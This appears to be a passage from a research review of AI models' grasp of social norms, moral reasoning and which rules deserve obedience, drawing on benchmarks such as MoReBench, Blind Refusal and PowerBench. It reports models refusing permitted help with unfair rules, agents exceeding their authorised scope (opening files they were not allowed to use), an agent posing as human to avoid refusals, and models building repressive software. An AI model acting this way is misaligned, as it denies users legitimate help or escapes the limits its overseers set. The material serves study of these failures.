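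GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were closer overall to those averages than any of the 555 participants' ratings. When Strimling and colleagues rounded the estimates to whole numbers, as the participants had to, GPT-4.5 still did better than 553 of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

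The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average rating and the people were giving their own. If the average for some case is 6.4, a man who rates it 8 because he sees nothing wrong with it is counted as off by 1.6, even though he might have guessed 6.4 if asked what other people think. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but reply that a judgment about what is appropriate is largely an estimate of a shared standard, and only partly a personal preference. That is reasonable for belching in church, but less so where people know they disagree with their neighbours.

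Even on a less generous reading, the models' ratings clearly reflect a great deal about how Americans expect one another to behave, but some are oddly wrong. GPT-4.5 rated the acceptability of waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while people rated it 7.7. It also rated reading in church as much less acceptable than people did. The models' errors were correlated, so agents from different companies might misjudge the same situation in the same way.

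Models predict ordinary norms well but struggle to learn the rules of an imaginary café. The main reason is probably that people have written an enormous amount about how to behave on buses and in churches, and models can draw on it, but they can't rely on it for a silly rule. The tasks also differ, because Strimling and colleagues' models only had to name a number, whereas a newcomer in NormGym has to notice evidence, remember it, and act correctly for up to 100 steps, with a single slip counting as failure.

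The texts a model has read are a poor guide to the norms of a community that is unusual or has changed its mind. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot that learns norms from texts may learn outdated ones, since children's stories, for example, may reflect parenting norms that have gone out of fashion. Strimling and colleagues' participants gave their ratings in January 2023, and a good prediction of the average American's view then may be wrong about one town today.

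A real agent would have both sources of knowledge. It can start from what people in the country generally accept, then revise this as it sees what a town's residents do and punish. If the town is fairly typical, the agent may need to learn very little. NormGym therefore probably makes the problem look harder than it would be in most places, while the Swedish results make it look easier than it would be in a place with unusual or changing norms. The models' habit of ignoring other people's unpunished behaviour would do the most harm in such a place, because they could keep following an outdated norm long after everyone around them had dropped it. NormGym can't measure this directly, since its norms stay fixed throughout an episode.

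None of these experiments involved a democratic norm such as due process, the principle that nobody should be penalised without a fair hearing. Models' training data surely includes a lot about due process, and unlike a rule about zigzag queues, the principle has reasons behind it that a model could use in an unfamiliar case. So a low score in NormGym doesn't mean that an agent would fail to recognise it. But the agent would still need local knowledge to apply the principle to the supplier accused on social media of tax evasion. It would have to find out whether businesses in that town usually wait for a court ruling, and what residents think of those that don't. Much of the evidence would be in how the town has treated other businesses, and the models in NormGym used that kind of evidence least.

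## Can AI systems reason well about contested moral questions?

A model that has trouble learning a town's customs might still respond sensibly when a retailer's supplier is accused of tax evasion, because there are good reasons not to punish anyone over a rumour. But it is hard to test whether a model can follow such reasons. Thoughtful people disagree about whether the retailer should wait for a conviction or for the end of an appeal, so there is no agreed answer to grade the model against. A model may also give a sensible answer by imitating the large amount of writing about ethics in its training data.

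In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reported that people rated a language model's moral evaluations higher than human ones, especially when the case involved direct harm to a person.

Julia Haas and colleagues think such ratings show too little. Their 2026 *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguishes *moral performance*, giving morally acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that talking about a model's moral expertise assumes a capacity that nobody has tests for.

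### What a better test would need

Models' training data includes the standard moral test questions and what experts wrote about them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions, absent from that data, that can detect when a model gives the answer it predicts the questioner would like. One of their examples is a case of artificial insemination in which a father is also a half-brother.

They also want testers to ask the same question in several ways, because a model's answer can depend on how the question is asked. In one study they cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open-ended reply.

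Another difficulty is that a moral judgment depends on many considerations at once. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose writing questions with parts that testers can swap, some morally relevant and some not. In the purchasing case, changing the official's political party should not alter the agent's answer, but attaching a genuine court order should.

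The last difficulty is that moral standards differ between cultures and between areas of life, and clever questions can't remove it. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may eventually need a joint effort to write separate tests for different cultures.

None of this would prove that a model has the right reasons, because a perfect imitation would pass too. But a retailer only needs to know whether the agent will keep giving sensible answers in untested situations, and an agent that responds to the relevant features of a case is more likely to do that than one that has memorised verdicts.

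### Asking people to choose the better answer

An early experiment from Lazar's laboratory tested the steps of moral reasoning separately. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve short cases from published datasets to six models and 22 members of the public. They had to list the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgment, and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers at each step and chose the better one, without knowing who or what had written them.

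No model did significantly worse than the public at any step, and GPT-4o did significantly better at four of the five. But its lead was modest. At identifying relevant features, where the lead was largest (0.33 in log-odds), a judge would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared twelve new cases. They removed morally loaded language, which tells a reader at once what is at stake, and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also recruited twelve professional philosophers. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and a judge would prefer its answer only about 41% of the time. GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Llama 3.3 and the philosophers did about as well as the public.

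Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary test cases overstate the models' ability by sparing them the hardest part of the task, which is picking out the relevant details. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because the second round used entirely different cases. The models may have done worse because they had never seen the new cases before, not because irrelevant details distracted them. That would suggest their first-round answers were imitation. A cleaner test would have added irrelevant details to the original twelve cases.

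The comparison also disadvantaged the models, because for each case Kilov and colleagues picked the best of four to six answers from the public but used the first answer each model gave. Oddly, the philosophers did no better than anyone else. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps members of the public can't recognise better moral reasoning. If they can't, their votes are also weak evidence of how well the models reason.

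### Scoring answers against experts' criteria

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses detailed marking schemes, or *rubrics*, in place of the public's votes. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person asks the model for advice. In others, the model itself has to act, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

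Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and the negative ones describe things a good answer avoids. An invented rubric for the official's message shows how the scoring works:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that the supplier opposed the official's re-election | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Considers an innocent explanation for the message | +2 | No | 0 |
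| Mentions the cost of changing suppliers | +1 | Yes | 1 |
| Recommends threatening the official | −3 | No | 3 |

This answer earns 7 of 9 points, or 78%. Another language model is used to grade whether each answer meets each criterion, because there are too many answers for people to mark. Its grades match those of human experts fairly well but far from perfectly.

Lazar puts the best models' scores at around 60 to 70%. Chiu and colleagues also marked the models' *thinking traces*, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of the criteria about weighing considerations against one another. In one case about AI chess tutors, coaches worried that students would stop thinking for themselves, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect this worry with the likely effect on the students' next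 tournament.

Better scores in mathematics or programming did not predict better scores in moral reasoning. In several families of models, the smaller ones did best, probably because they write longer traces and so mention more of the items on the list.

Nobody can tell whether 65% is a poor score without knowing how people would do. The closest thing to a human baseline comes from Chiu and colleagues' checks on the rubrics, for which experts wrote analyses of about 500 words on 30 of the cases. Two sets of high-quality analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55. However, the paper describes a scale from 0 to 100, while its formula gives scores from −1 to 1. If 0.53 means 53%, the best models did better than the experts. If 0.53 is on the formula's scale, the experts earned about 77% of the points and did better than the best models.

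### When models write the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing everything a good answer might mention, while the models had to write an answer, and a good answer leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics too. On 100 of the dilemmas, they measured how much of each expert's rubric also appeared in the model's.

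| Model | Score for its own analysis | Share of experts' rubric that its rubric covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The 89% is less impressive given the results at the bottom of the table. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the experts' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its analyses scored 18 points lower. If a model can list considerations that it can barely use, the rubric-writing test measures knowledge of what people tend to bring up. That knowledge is an essential part of moral reasoning, but an agent also has to decide which considerations matter most. Zhu and Lazar agree that writing a rubric is a different task from organising a sound answer.

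Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' rubrics contained points the experts had missed. Even on 100 cases chosen to favour the experts, they counted 5,748 points that only a model made, across eleven models, and 2,542 that only the expert made. But 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The models and experts were about equal on consequences, harms and benefits. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers would not count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration.

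Zhu and Lazar also argue that the experts did not always follow the instructions for *MoReBench*, which were to write criteria that most good answers would meet. They conclude that 44% of the criteria were too specific. For example, a criterion might require an answer to identify a consideration and also explain how it affects the conclusion. After Zhu and Lazar rewrote these criteria, the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

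Some of the original criteria were probably unfair. But GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models being tested. The new criteria also hardly separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, which has only four billion parameters, scored 89.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models of early 2026, scored 90.2%. It is much more likely that the revised test is too easy to tell them apart than that they analyse moral dilemmas about equally well. The new scores undermine the claim that models are bad at moral reasoning, but they are weak evidence that models are good at it.

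### Does irrelevant detail mislead them?

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw et al., 2026) is the most direct test of distraction. According to Zhu and Lazar, the study found that incidental emotional context can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even when the case is not very ambiguous. The agent might therefore treat the official's request differently if his message opened with the death of his dog.

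Lazar reports a later study from his laboratory that seems to contradict this. His group generated more than 4,000 cases, covering different kinds of moral concern in settings from family life to public affairs, and kept the best 1,000. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then listed them again after the researchers added non-moral noise, a surrounding chat transcript, or distractors from the Shaw study itself. The two lists were largely the same. Lazar concludes that the models can, in effect, identify the morally relevant features despite the noise.

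Both results could be true, because Shaw and colleagues looked at judgments and Lazar's group looked at lists of features. A purchasing agent could list "possible political retaliation" whether or not the official mentions his dog, but give that risk less weight after reading something sad. A test that compares only the lists would miss the change in weight.

Lazar's group also used each model's own list from the clean case as its baseline. The test can therefore detect whether noise makes a model overlook something it would otherwise have noticed, but a model that overlooks the retaliation in both cases still gets a perfect score. Lazar separately worries that the test may be too easy, though he notes that a very small model, with half a billion parameters, failed it badly.

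The study of judgments is more worrying for a retailer because the agent acts on its judgment. An official who learns that sad stories are effective will tell them.

### Whether the answers fit together

Lazar expects coherence across cases to be the harder problem, and the results so far support him. In "Incoherent Values?", he, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury tested models' coherence using what they call ladders. A ladder is seven versions of one statement, each more worth choosing than the last. For example, a flood barrier might save one home on the lowest rung, five on the next, and 500 at the top. The model repeatedly chooses between a rung and an unrelated statement, such as "The town library stays open for another year."

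The researchers ran each comparison 20 times, swapping the order of the two statements in half of the runs, and recorded how often each statement won. A model with coherent values may prefer the library to one home, or to fifty, but it should not choose the barrier less often when the barrier saves more homes. If the barrier's win rates were 5, 10, 25, 40, 60, 85 and 100% as the number of homes increased, the model's preferences would be coherent. If the fourth rate were 20% instead, they would not be, because the barrier would win less often than it did when it saved fewer homes.

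They compared each of 100 ladders with 30 statements, which makes 3,000 such sequences and 420,000 choices per model. The score must be the proportion of cases that don't violate the expected order, although Lazar describes it as the proportion that do, because he also says that GLM 4.5 Base, a model without post-training, scored 10% and that the best models were vastly better, at between 70% and 80%. A case must also be a whole ladder compared with one statement, or something similar, because even random answers would put about half of all neighbouring rungs in the right order.

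On this reading, the best models were inconsistent somewhere on the ladder in 20 to 30% of cases. Some of those inconsistencies may be due to chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of choosing the barrier on one rung and a 60% chance on the next. With only 20 choices per rung, it would choose the barrier more often on the first rung about one time in five. Unless the scoring allows for this, it would penalize a model with perfectly ordered values.

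Chance may not explain all of it, because the models were more coherent about statements close to what developers cover in alignment training. Lazar's untested explanation is that post-training gives a model a stable character only in familiar cases, and that elsewhere the model falls back on the jumble of characters it learned from its original training text. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly holds that agents lack the structural prerequisites for coherent alignment, and proposes measuring these before anyone decides which values an agent should have.

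Lazar does not claim that these forced choices predict what a model would do in practice. But such incoherence would matter a lot in a public office. Suppose a benefits agency's AI agent approves a claim from a parent with one child and rejects an otherwise identical claim from a parent with two. It could give a plausible explanation for each decision, so neither parent would see anything wrong. Someone would have to compare the files to discover that the agent had treated the needier family worse.

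### Is competence on single cases solved?

In July 2026, Lazar wrote that *local* moral competence (competence on one case at a time) is "either solved or solvable" for written vignettes. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. They disagree partly about what "moral competence" means. Lazar asks whether the analysis is reasonable, while Haas and colleagues also want evidence that the model produced it for the right reasons.

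Given a clear written case, the best models can name most of the considerations an expert would find relevant, and often more, so it is fair to call that skill "solved." There is much less evidence that they can weigh those considerations well. Zhu and Lazar say that their rubrics can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning behind it.

The claim that the problem is solvable is a forecast. Lazar thinks it would be trivial to use post-training to turn models' skill at writing rubrics into better analyses. He may be right, since both tasks require the same knowledge. But Zhu and Lazar have not yet trained a model this way, and they write that closing the gap will take philosophically rigorous methods.

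Many of the encouraging results come from Lazar's laboratory, which has a stake in showing that its research programme works. There is no sign that it hides results unfavourable to models, since it has published several, including the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues and the study of ladders. In *MoReBench*, however, an independent group drew gloomier conclusions from the same dilemmas, and an independent replication of the 1,000-case study would help.

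The restriction to written vignettes matters more than any of this. The dilemmas in *MoReBench* average 195 words, and someone has already selected the details relevant to the problem. Lazar himself says that anyone who has reduced a real situation to under 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. The purchasing agent has to do that work itself. It might find the official's message among a thousand others, the supplier's part in the election in a local newspaper, and the retailer's pending building permit in another department's files. It has to realise that these facts are related before it can see that there is a moral problem to analyse.

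Researchers have begun to test models on less tidy material. Models scored far below humans on *EgoNormia*, a 2025 test of understanding social norms that uses first-person video. Lazar's group doubted the test's multiple-choice answers and built its own test from 190 video clips that it labelled. The new test has no human scores for comparison yet, and Lazar makes no definitive claim about how well models reason from what they see.

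### Questions that divide citizens

The experiments provide the least evidence about politics. Kilov and colleagues left legal and political questions out of their cases to avoid mixing moral judgment with disputes about institutions and legitimacy. But such disputes will make up much of the work of a system that summarises public comments for a city council.

Suppose a council is deciding whether to open a homeless shelter, and residents have made ten good arguments for it and ten against. A summary that includes 18 of the 20 covers 90% of them, about as well as the best models covered the experts' rubrics. The summary is good if it omits one argument from each side. But if it omits two of the opponents' arguments, the council reads ten arguments for the shelter and eight against, and the coverage score is still 90%. Such a small slant would be easy to overlook in one town, and the same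 model might repeat it in summaries for a thousand towns.

Models seem to handle some moral outlooks better than others. In a separate part of *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues told models to reason according to a particular theory in 150 cases. The models averaged 65.9% with Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% with Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total effect on happiness. They averaged 58.0% with Aristotle's ethics of character and 56.7% with David Gauthier's theory, which bases morality on what self-interested people would agree to. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the first two are more common in academic writing, or that training methods favour them. Each theory also had its own rubrics, and those for the other two may be harder to satisfy. But if the difference is real, a resident who opposes the shelter because of its effect on the neighbourhood's character may get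 a weaker statement of her case than one who weighs harms and benefits.

A direct test of political even-handedness would use pairs of requests that differ only in which side they favour. A tester could send the purchasing agent the official's message 200 times, describing him as a member of one party in half the messages and of the other party in the rest. If the agent resisted 95 of the first hundred and 85 of the second, its overall rate would be a respectable 90%, but officials of the second party would get their way three times as often as officials of the first. For the council, the tester could ask for the best case for the shelter and the best case against it, then have people from both sides judge whether each was fair.

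Treating both sides symmetrically is sometimes the wrong goal, however. If opponents say that crime rose after the last shelter opened, but police figures show that it fell, a summary that presents the claim and the figures as two equal opinions misinforms the council. The system should report that people are worried about crime and also give the figures. It then has to separate what evidence can settle from what depends on people's values, and citizens sometimes disagree about which questions belong in each group.

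A model might pass all these tests and still have no right to decide whether the shelter opens, since that depends on how residents weigh the needs of homeless people against the wishes of the neighbours. The case for letting models set out the arguments is already fairly strong, provided someone checks the summaries for slant. The experiments offer very little support for letting models weigh the arguments on the town's behalf, because weighing is the step the experiments have tested least well.

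## Can AI systems tell which rules and orders deserve obedience?

Suppose the council votes to open the homeless shelter. A city clerk who argued against it still has to process the lease, because the council had the right to decide. If the mayor then tells her to delete the opponents' comments from the public record, she should refuse, even if she now supports the shelter. A democracy needs people who can do both, because elections would change very little if clerks carried out only the decisions they liked, and a mayor could do as he pleased until the next election if they carried out every order.

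An AI system in the clerk's job could fail by deferring too much. It might delete the comments because the mayor said so, or tell residents to put up with a rule that nobody had the right to make. It could also overstep by blocking a lease the council had approved or by using powers nobody gave it.

Too much deference is most dangerous in the armed forces, where a coup can fail because soldiers refuse to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a head of state might deploy military AI systems loyal only to him.

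### Helping people get round bad rules

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested deference by asking models to help people break rules. They took inspiration from requests that people post in online forums, and used political philosophy to sort the reasons why a rule may not deserve compliance:

- The authority may be illegitimate. A shopkeeper wants to evade a curfew imposed by a military junta, even though the curfew itself may be sensible.
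- The content may be indefensible. A housing association charges the owners of cheap and expensive homes the same fee for a pool that only the expensive section can use.
- The authority may apply the rule unfairly. A city fines one street vendor for having no permit and ignores the other vendors without permits on the same block.
- A good rule may have a justified exception. A traveller with a flight in two hours climbs through a friend's window to fetch a passport, because the friend would agree but is unreachable.

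Pattison and colleagues combined these reasons with 19 types of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the cases as informal requests of 50 to 200 words. Every user asked for help breaking the rule, because a model could help with a different request, such as writing a complaint, without helping to break the rule. Automated checks rejected a case if a reader couldn't tell whether the rule was bad, if the user's plan involved a separate wrong such as forgery, or if a politically moderate person could plausibly defend the rule. The final set of 1,290 cases included a control group in which the rules clearly deserve compliance.

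Eighteen model versions from seven families answered the requests, and GPT-5.4 classified the answers. Two human reviewers agreed closely with it about which answers helped. An answer counted as help only if the user could act on it to get round the rule, so sympathy or a suggestion to see a lawyer counted as refusal.

The models helped with 24.6% of requests to get round bad rules and 4.2% of requests to get round good ones. They therefore distinguished between the two to some extent, but refused about three-quarters of the requests that Pattison and colleagues thought they should grant.

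The model families differed a lot. Five versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of requests to evade bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of them, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade good rules. Claude and Gemini did best, although no model often helped evade bad rules while rarely helping evade good ones.

Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok 4 is more permissive but not more discriminating. That conclusion depends on the measure, because Grok 4 helps users evade bad rules 24.5 percentage points more often than good ones, slightly more than the overall gap of 20.3 points. Still, a public agency should not use a model that helps with one in three requests to evade good rules.

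Some of the refusals may have had a better justification. An automated check flagged 57.4% of the bad-rule cases as requiring knowledge that could itself be dangerous, often about computer or physical security. Lazar has since written that the cases involved no prospect of harm, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, though the check may have flagged too many. The models refused in 59.6% of the unflagged cases, which is still a high rate but a fairer estimate of the problem than 75%.

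### Why the models refuse

The models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of the bad-rule cases but only 4.5% of the control cases. Pattison and colleagues infer that the models can reason about a rule's legitimacy but do not act on that reasoning. Their figures imply that the models discussed the rule's merits in about 61% of the answers in which they helped and 56.5% of those in which they refused, so the discussion made little difference to whether they helped.

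However, the human reviewers thought that GPT-5.4 credited models with such discussion too often, so the true shares are probably lower. "Blind" is also an odd word for a refusal that comes after the model has considered whether the rule is fair.

Lazar blames post-training, in which developers teach models to obey the rules that apply to the models themselves. He thinks this leads models to insist that users obey rules too, however absurd. He is especially critical of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guide to how its models should behave, which he thinks deliberately instructs them to be "toadies". More time to reason did not help. GPT-5.4 assisted with 9.9% of the bad-rule requests without extra reasoning and 9.7% with it.

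A developer would probably reply that a model can't verify the user's story. In the experiment, the city is singling out the street vendor because the case was written that way. In real life, the model has only the user's account, and a vendor fined for selling spoiled food might tell the same story.

How much this matters depends on the harm a lie could do. Suppose helping an honest user does one unit of good and helping a dishonest one does three units of harm. The model should then help only if more than 75% of the people who tell this story are honest. But if helping a liar does only a tenth of a unit of harm, as it might in a dispute over a swimming pool, the model should help if more than about 9% are honest. The developer's reply therefore justifies caution about disabling a security system, but hardly justifies refusing to help people with their housing associations.

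People who answer questions in online forums can't verify the stories either. *Blind Refusal*, an article by members of Lazar's group in the Philosophy of Computing newsletter, reports that Claude and Gemini often consider how trustworthy the user seems. A model can account for the risk of deception without turning almost everyone away.

A better objection is that evading a bad rule may not be the best response to it. The vendor may be able to appeal, and a model that explains how has given him useful advice, though the study counts that response as a refusal. This objection is much weaker when the rule comes from a junta that hears no appeals. The models did, rightly, help somewhat more often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) than when an exception was justified (22.7%).

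Pattison and colleagues (forthcoming, Conference on Language Modelling 2026) also tested only obvious injustices. They left out rules whose fairness citizens dispute, which cause most of the arguments in a working democracy.

### Requests from people with power

A model that defers too much to bad rules might still refuse to help anyone create them. Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 requests for help that would give a government or an AI company undue control over people. Some were explicit, such as a request for a facial recognition system to identify protest organisers. Others used euphemisms or developed over several messages. In the hardest version, the user asked for a routine change to software whose code plainly served an authoritarian purpose.

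Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. But when the request was a coding task, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Language models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings.

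Hall's conclusion that models currently cannot evaluate the systems they help to build is probably too strong. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to improve code for targeting political dissidents. In another case it flagged a serious concern, so it had noticed the software's purpose, but it did the work anyway.

Hall also takes seriously the argument that models should not refuse such requests. An official's request for help to "streamline content moderation workflows" could be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression, depending on facts the model can't access. If the model refuses whatever sounds suspicious, a private company ends up deciding what an elected government may do.

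The newsletter by Lazar's group treats the two studies as complementary evidence that models are inclined to carry out authoritarian instructions and disinclined to help people resist them. For GPT-5.4, a better explanation may be that it declines most requests that sound risky. It refused most people who wanted to get around a bad rule, but it also refused everyone who directly asked for help with repression. A model that deferred to authoritarians would have helped the second group.

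In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) found some support for that explanation. They gave 24 models various requests for help gaining power or taking it from others, along with control requests unrelated to power. Models that refused one kind of request unusually often tended to refuse the other kinds too, including the controls.

Refusal rates still depended on the kind of request. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests from users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone. They refused 14.5% when the user wanted someone else to lose power, and 23.6% when the user wanted to take that power for themselves. The rates rose in this sequence for every model. The refusal rate for power grabs rose from 13.8% when they took power from an individual to 41.3% when they took it from a whole society.

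That pattern is reassuring, but it does not show that models resist *illegitimate* power, because the requests Martorell and colleagues wrote specified no method and involved nothing illegal. Someone who wants to unseat a mayor at the next election is also trying to take power from another person, and a democracy depends on people doing that. Whether a seizure of power is legitimate depends mostly on how it happens and whether anyone can reverse it, and the requests included neither detail.

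The user's existing power also made little difference. Martorell and colleagues found that models did not refuse dominant users detectably more often than newcomers in any of the three categories, and pooling the categories showed only a modest effect. They nonetheless suggest that models may oppose the entrenchment of power.

### Deference without an order

A model may also follow a government's limits on speech without being ordered to. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports a test in which ten commercial models were asked to write material criticising leaders and governments. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the leader or government was repressive.

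*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared requests that were identical except for the country they concerned. Models from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was a peaceful show of support for the government. Research on Chinese censorship has found a similar concern with collective action. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether regulation, training data or something else produced the pattern in the models.

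If someone asks such a model to help organise a march, it may refuse without citing any law or order that they could challenge.

Whoever deploys a model can also push it towards authoritarian views through the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) found in *AuAu* that a simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian attitudes. A model may therefore pass a test with no system prompt, like those run by Hall and by Pattison and colleagues, but behave differently in a ministry that writes its own prompt.

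### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

As Martorell and colleagues note, Anthropic has published the principle that its models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI has published the principle that its models should not erode civic participation.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to judge legitimacy for itself. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a process that people widely recognise as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate power grab, as some soldiers and officials would, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also wants Claude to support checks on power whether or not the law currently requires them.

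OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a ranking of instructions. Instructions from the developer who built the application override the user's, and OpenAI's own rules override both. OpenAI rules out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance, and tells the model not to break the law. The model can therefore reject an unlawful order because a higher rule forbids it, without judging who was entitled to give it.

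The two approaches would differ most over lawful abuses of power. Suppose a governing party uses its majority to postpone the next election by five years, and an official asks a model to draft the announcement. A model that checks only whether the order is lawful may well comply. A model that assesses legitimacy has a reason to hesitate, but it might also hesitate over a controversial court reform that voters had knowingly chosen.

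Lazar prefers Anthropic's approach because he thinks it relies more on open-ended moral reasoning. The experiments support him only in part. Claude distinguished good rules from bad ones better than GPT-5.4 did, but so did Gemini, and Google has not published its post-training approach. Claude and GPT-5.4 did equally well on Hall's direct requests. Neither company's principles made much difference when the request was a coding task.

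### Agents that exceed their authority

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The UK AI Security Institute had reported in August on agents that exceeded their authorisation.

An AI agent that exceeds its authority may not know where that authority ends, or it may know and carry on anyway. The breach looks the same in both cases. Suppose a benefits agency lets its agent read an applicant's income records, and the agent also opens her medical file to help assess the claim. It may reach a better decision as a result, but it has overstepped the limits the legislature set on which records the agency could use.

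Testers could ask the agent, in a separate conversation, whether it is allowed to open medical files. If it answers no 98 times out of 100 but opens the file in 20 of 100 claims, ignorance of the rule could explain about two of those 20 cases, but not the other 18.

Even then, the agent may have failed to connect the rule with the file in front of it. Similarly, models that reject an explicit request for repression will fix the code of a repressive system. To check whether the agent overlooked the rule, the testers could make it state before each step whether it has permission. If the breaches nearly disappear, it had probably been overlooking the rule. If it states that it has no permission and then opens the file, it is failing to act on a norm that it can identify.

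When an agent breaks limits it was clearly told about, ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because current models can competently discuss whether a rule is fair. Ignorance is more plausible when the limits are unwritten, since even the best models in NormGym broke about half of the norms they had to work out for themselves.

Other models might partly check an overreaching agent if it has to ask them for help. Martorell and colleagues found that the odds of a model refusing a request to shift power roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. But an agent could avoid these higher odds of refusal by posing as a human.

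Making models less deferential could make them overstep more often. A model that learns to disregard absurd rules may decide that the restriction on medical files is absurd. Developers could reduce this risk by having models leave rule-breaking, such as civil disobedience, to people. A model could explain to a tenant how to get round an unfair rule, but never extend its own powers. If it thought an order was illegitimate, it could refuse openly instead of secretly working against it.

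However, declining an order is not always modest. If an election office's AI agent refuses to publish the results because it doubts the electoral commission's authority, it may stop the winner from taking office.

### Looking for civic concepts inside a model

Researchers can also look for an agent's knowledge of norms in its internal activity. Ceresa and Ceresa argue in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, an April 2026 preprint, that a model needs four concepts to make sense of public life. *Role* is the position from which someone acts, such as judge or teacher. *Responsibility* is what that position obliges them to do. *Relationship* covers the links between positions, including who has authority over whom. *Purpose* is the public good an institution is meant to serve. The clerk uses all four when she recognises that a mayor has no right to edit the public record.

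Ceresa and Ceresa gave models pairs of prompts that differed by one word. To test role, they told the model to pretend to be a "communal" person responding to an everyday situation, such as a child falling over in a park, and then an "independent" person in the same situation. A model's internal activity can be written as a long list of numbers. By comparing these lists for 100 situations, they found the direction in which "communal" activity differed from "independent" activity.

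The researchers then gave the model 35 new situations that contained neither word, and measured where its activity fell along that direction. A score near 1 means the activity resembled the "communal" activity, and a score near 0 means it resembled the "independent" one. They tested the other concepts the same way and compared the results with an existing measure of honesty.

| Concept and words compared | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
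|---|---|---|---|
| Role: communal or independent | −0.047 | 0.008 | −0.039 |
| Purpose: collaborative or independent | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.334 |
| Responsibility: obligated or independent | 0.219 | 0.052 | −0.176 |
| Relationship: accountable or independent | 0.810 | 0.326 | 0.801 |
| Honesty: honest or dishonest | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.905 |

Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that the models have civic concepts but by default treat people as independent individuals. They think this is because developers have trained models to be honest and helpful and never made civic concepts a goal of training.

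The comparison with honesty is unfair because "communal" and "independent" are not opposites in the way that honesty and dishonesty are. A good assistant should nearly always be honest, but a democracy needs people to be both communal and independent. Citizens want a judge to be independent, for example. A low score may therefore not be a deficit. The test also may not measure the concept that Ceresa and Ceresa describe, since a "communal person" is not the same as a person with a public role.

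Ceresa and Ceresa write that civic structure did not improve between Llama 2 and Llama 3, although the score for purpose more than doubled and the score for responsibility fell. All three models are small and well behind the state of the art. Ceresa and Ceresa acknowledge that larger models may differ, and that they measured internal representations, not behaviour. They deliberately left institutions out of the situations, so the results show little about whether a model can distinguish a valid order from an invalid one.

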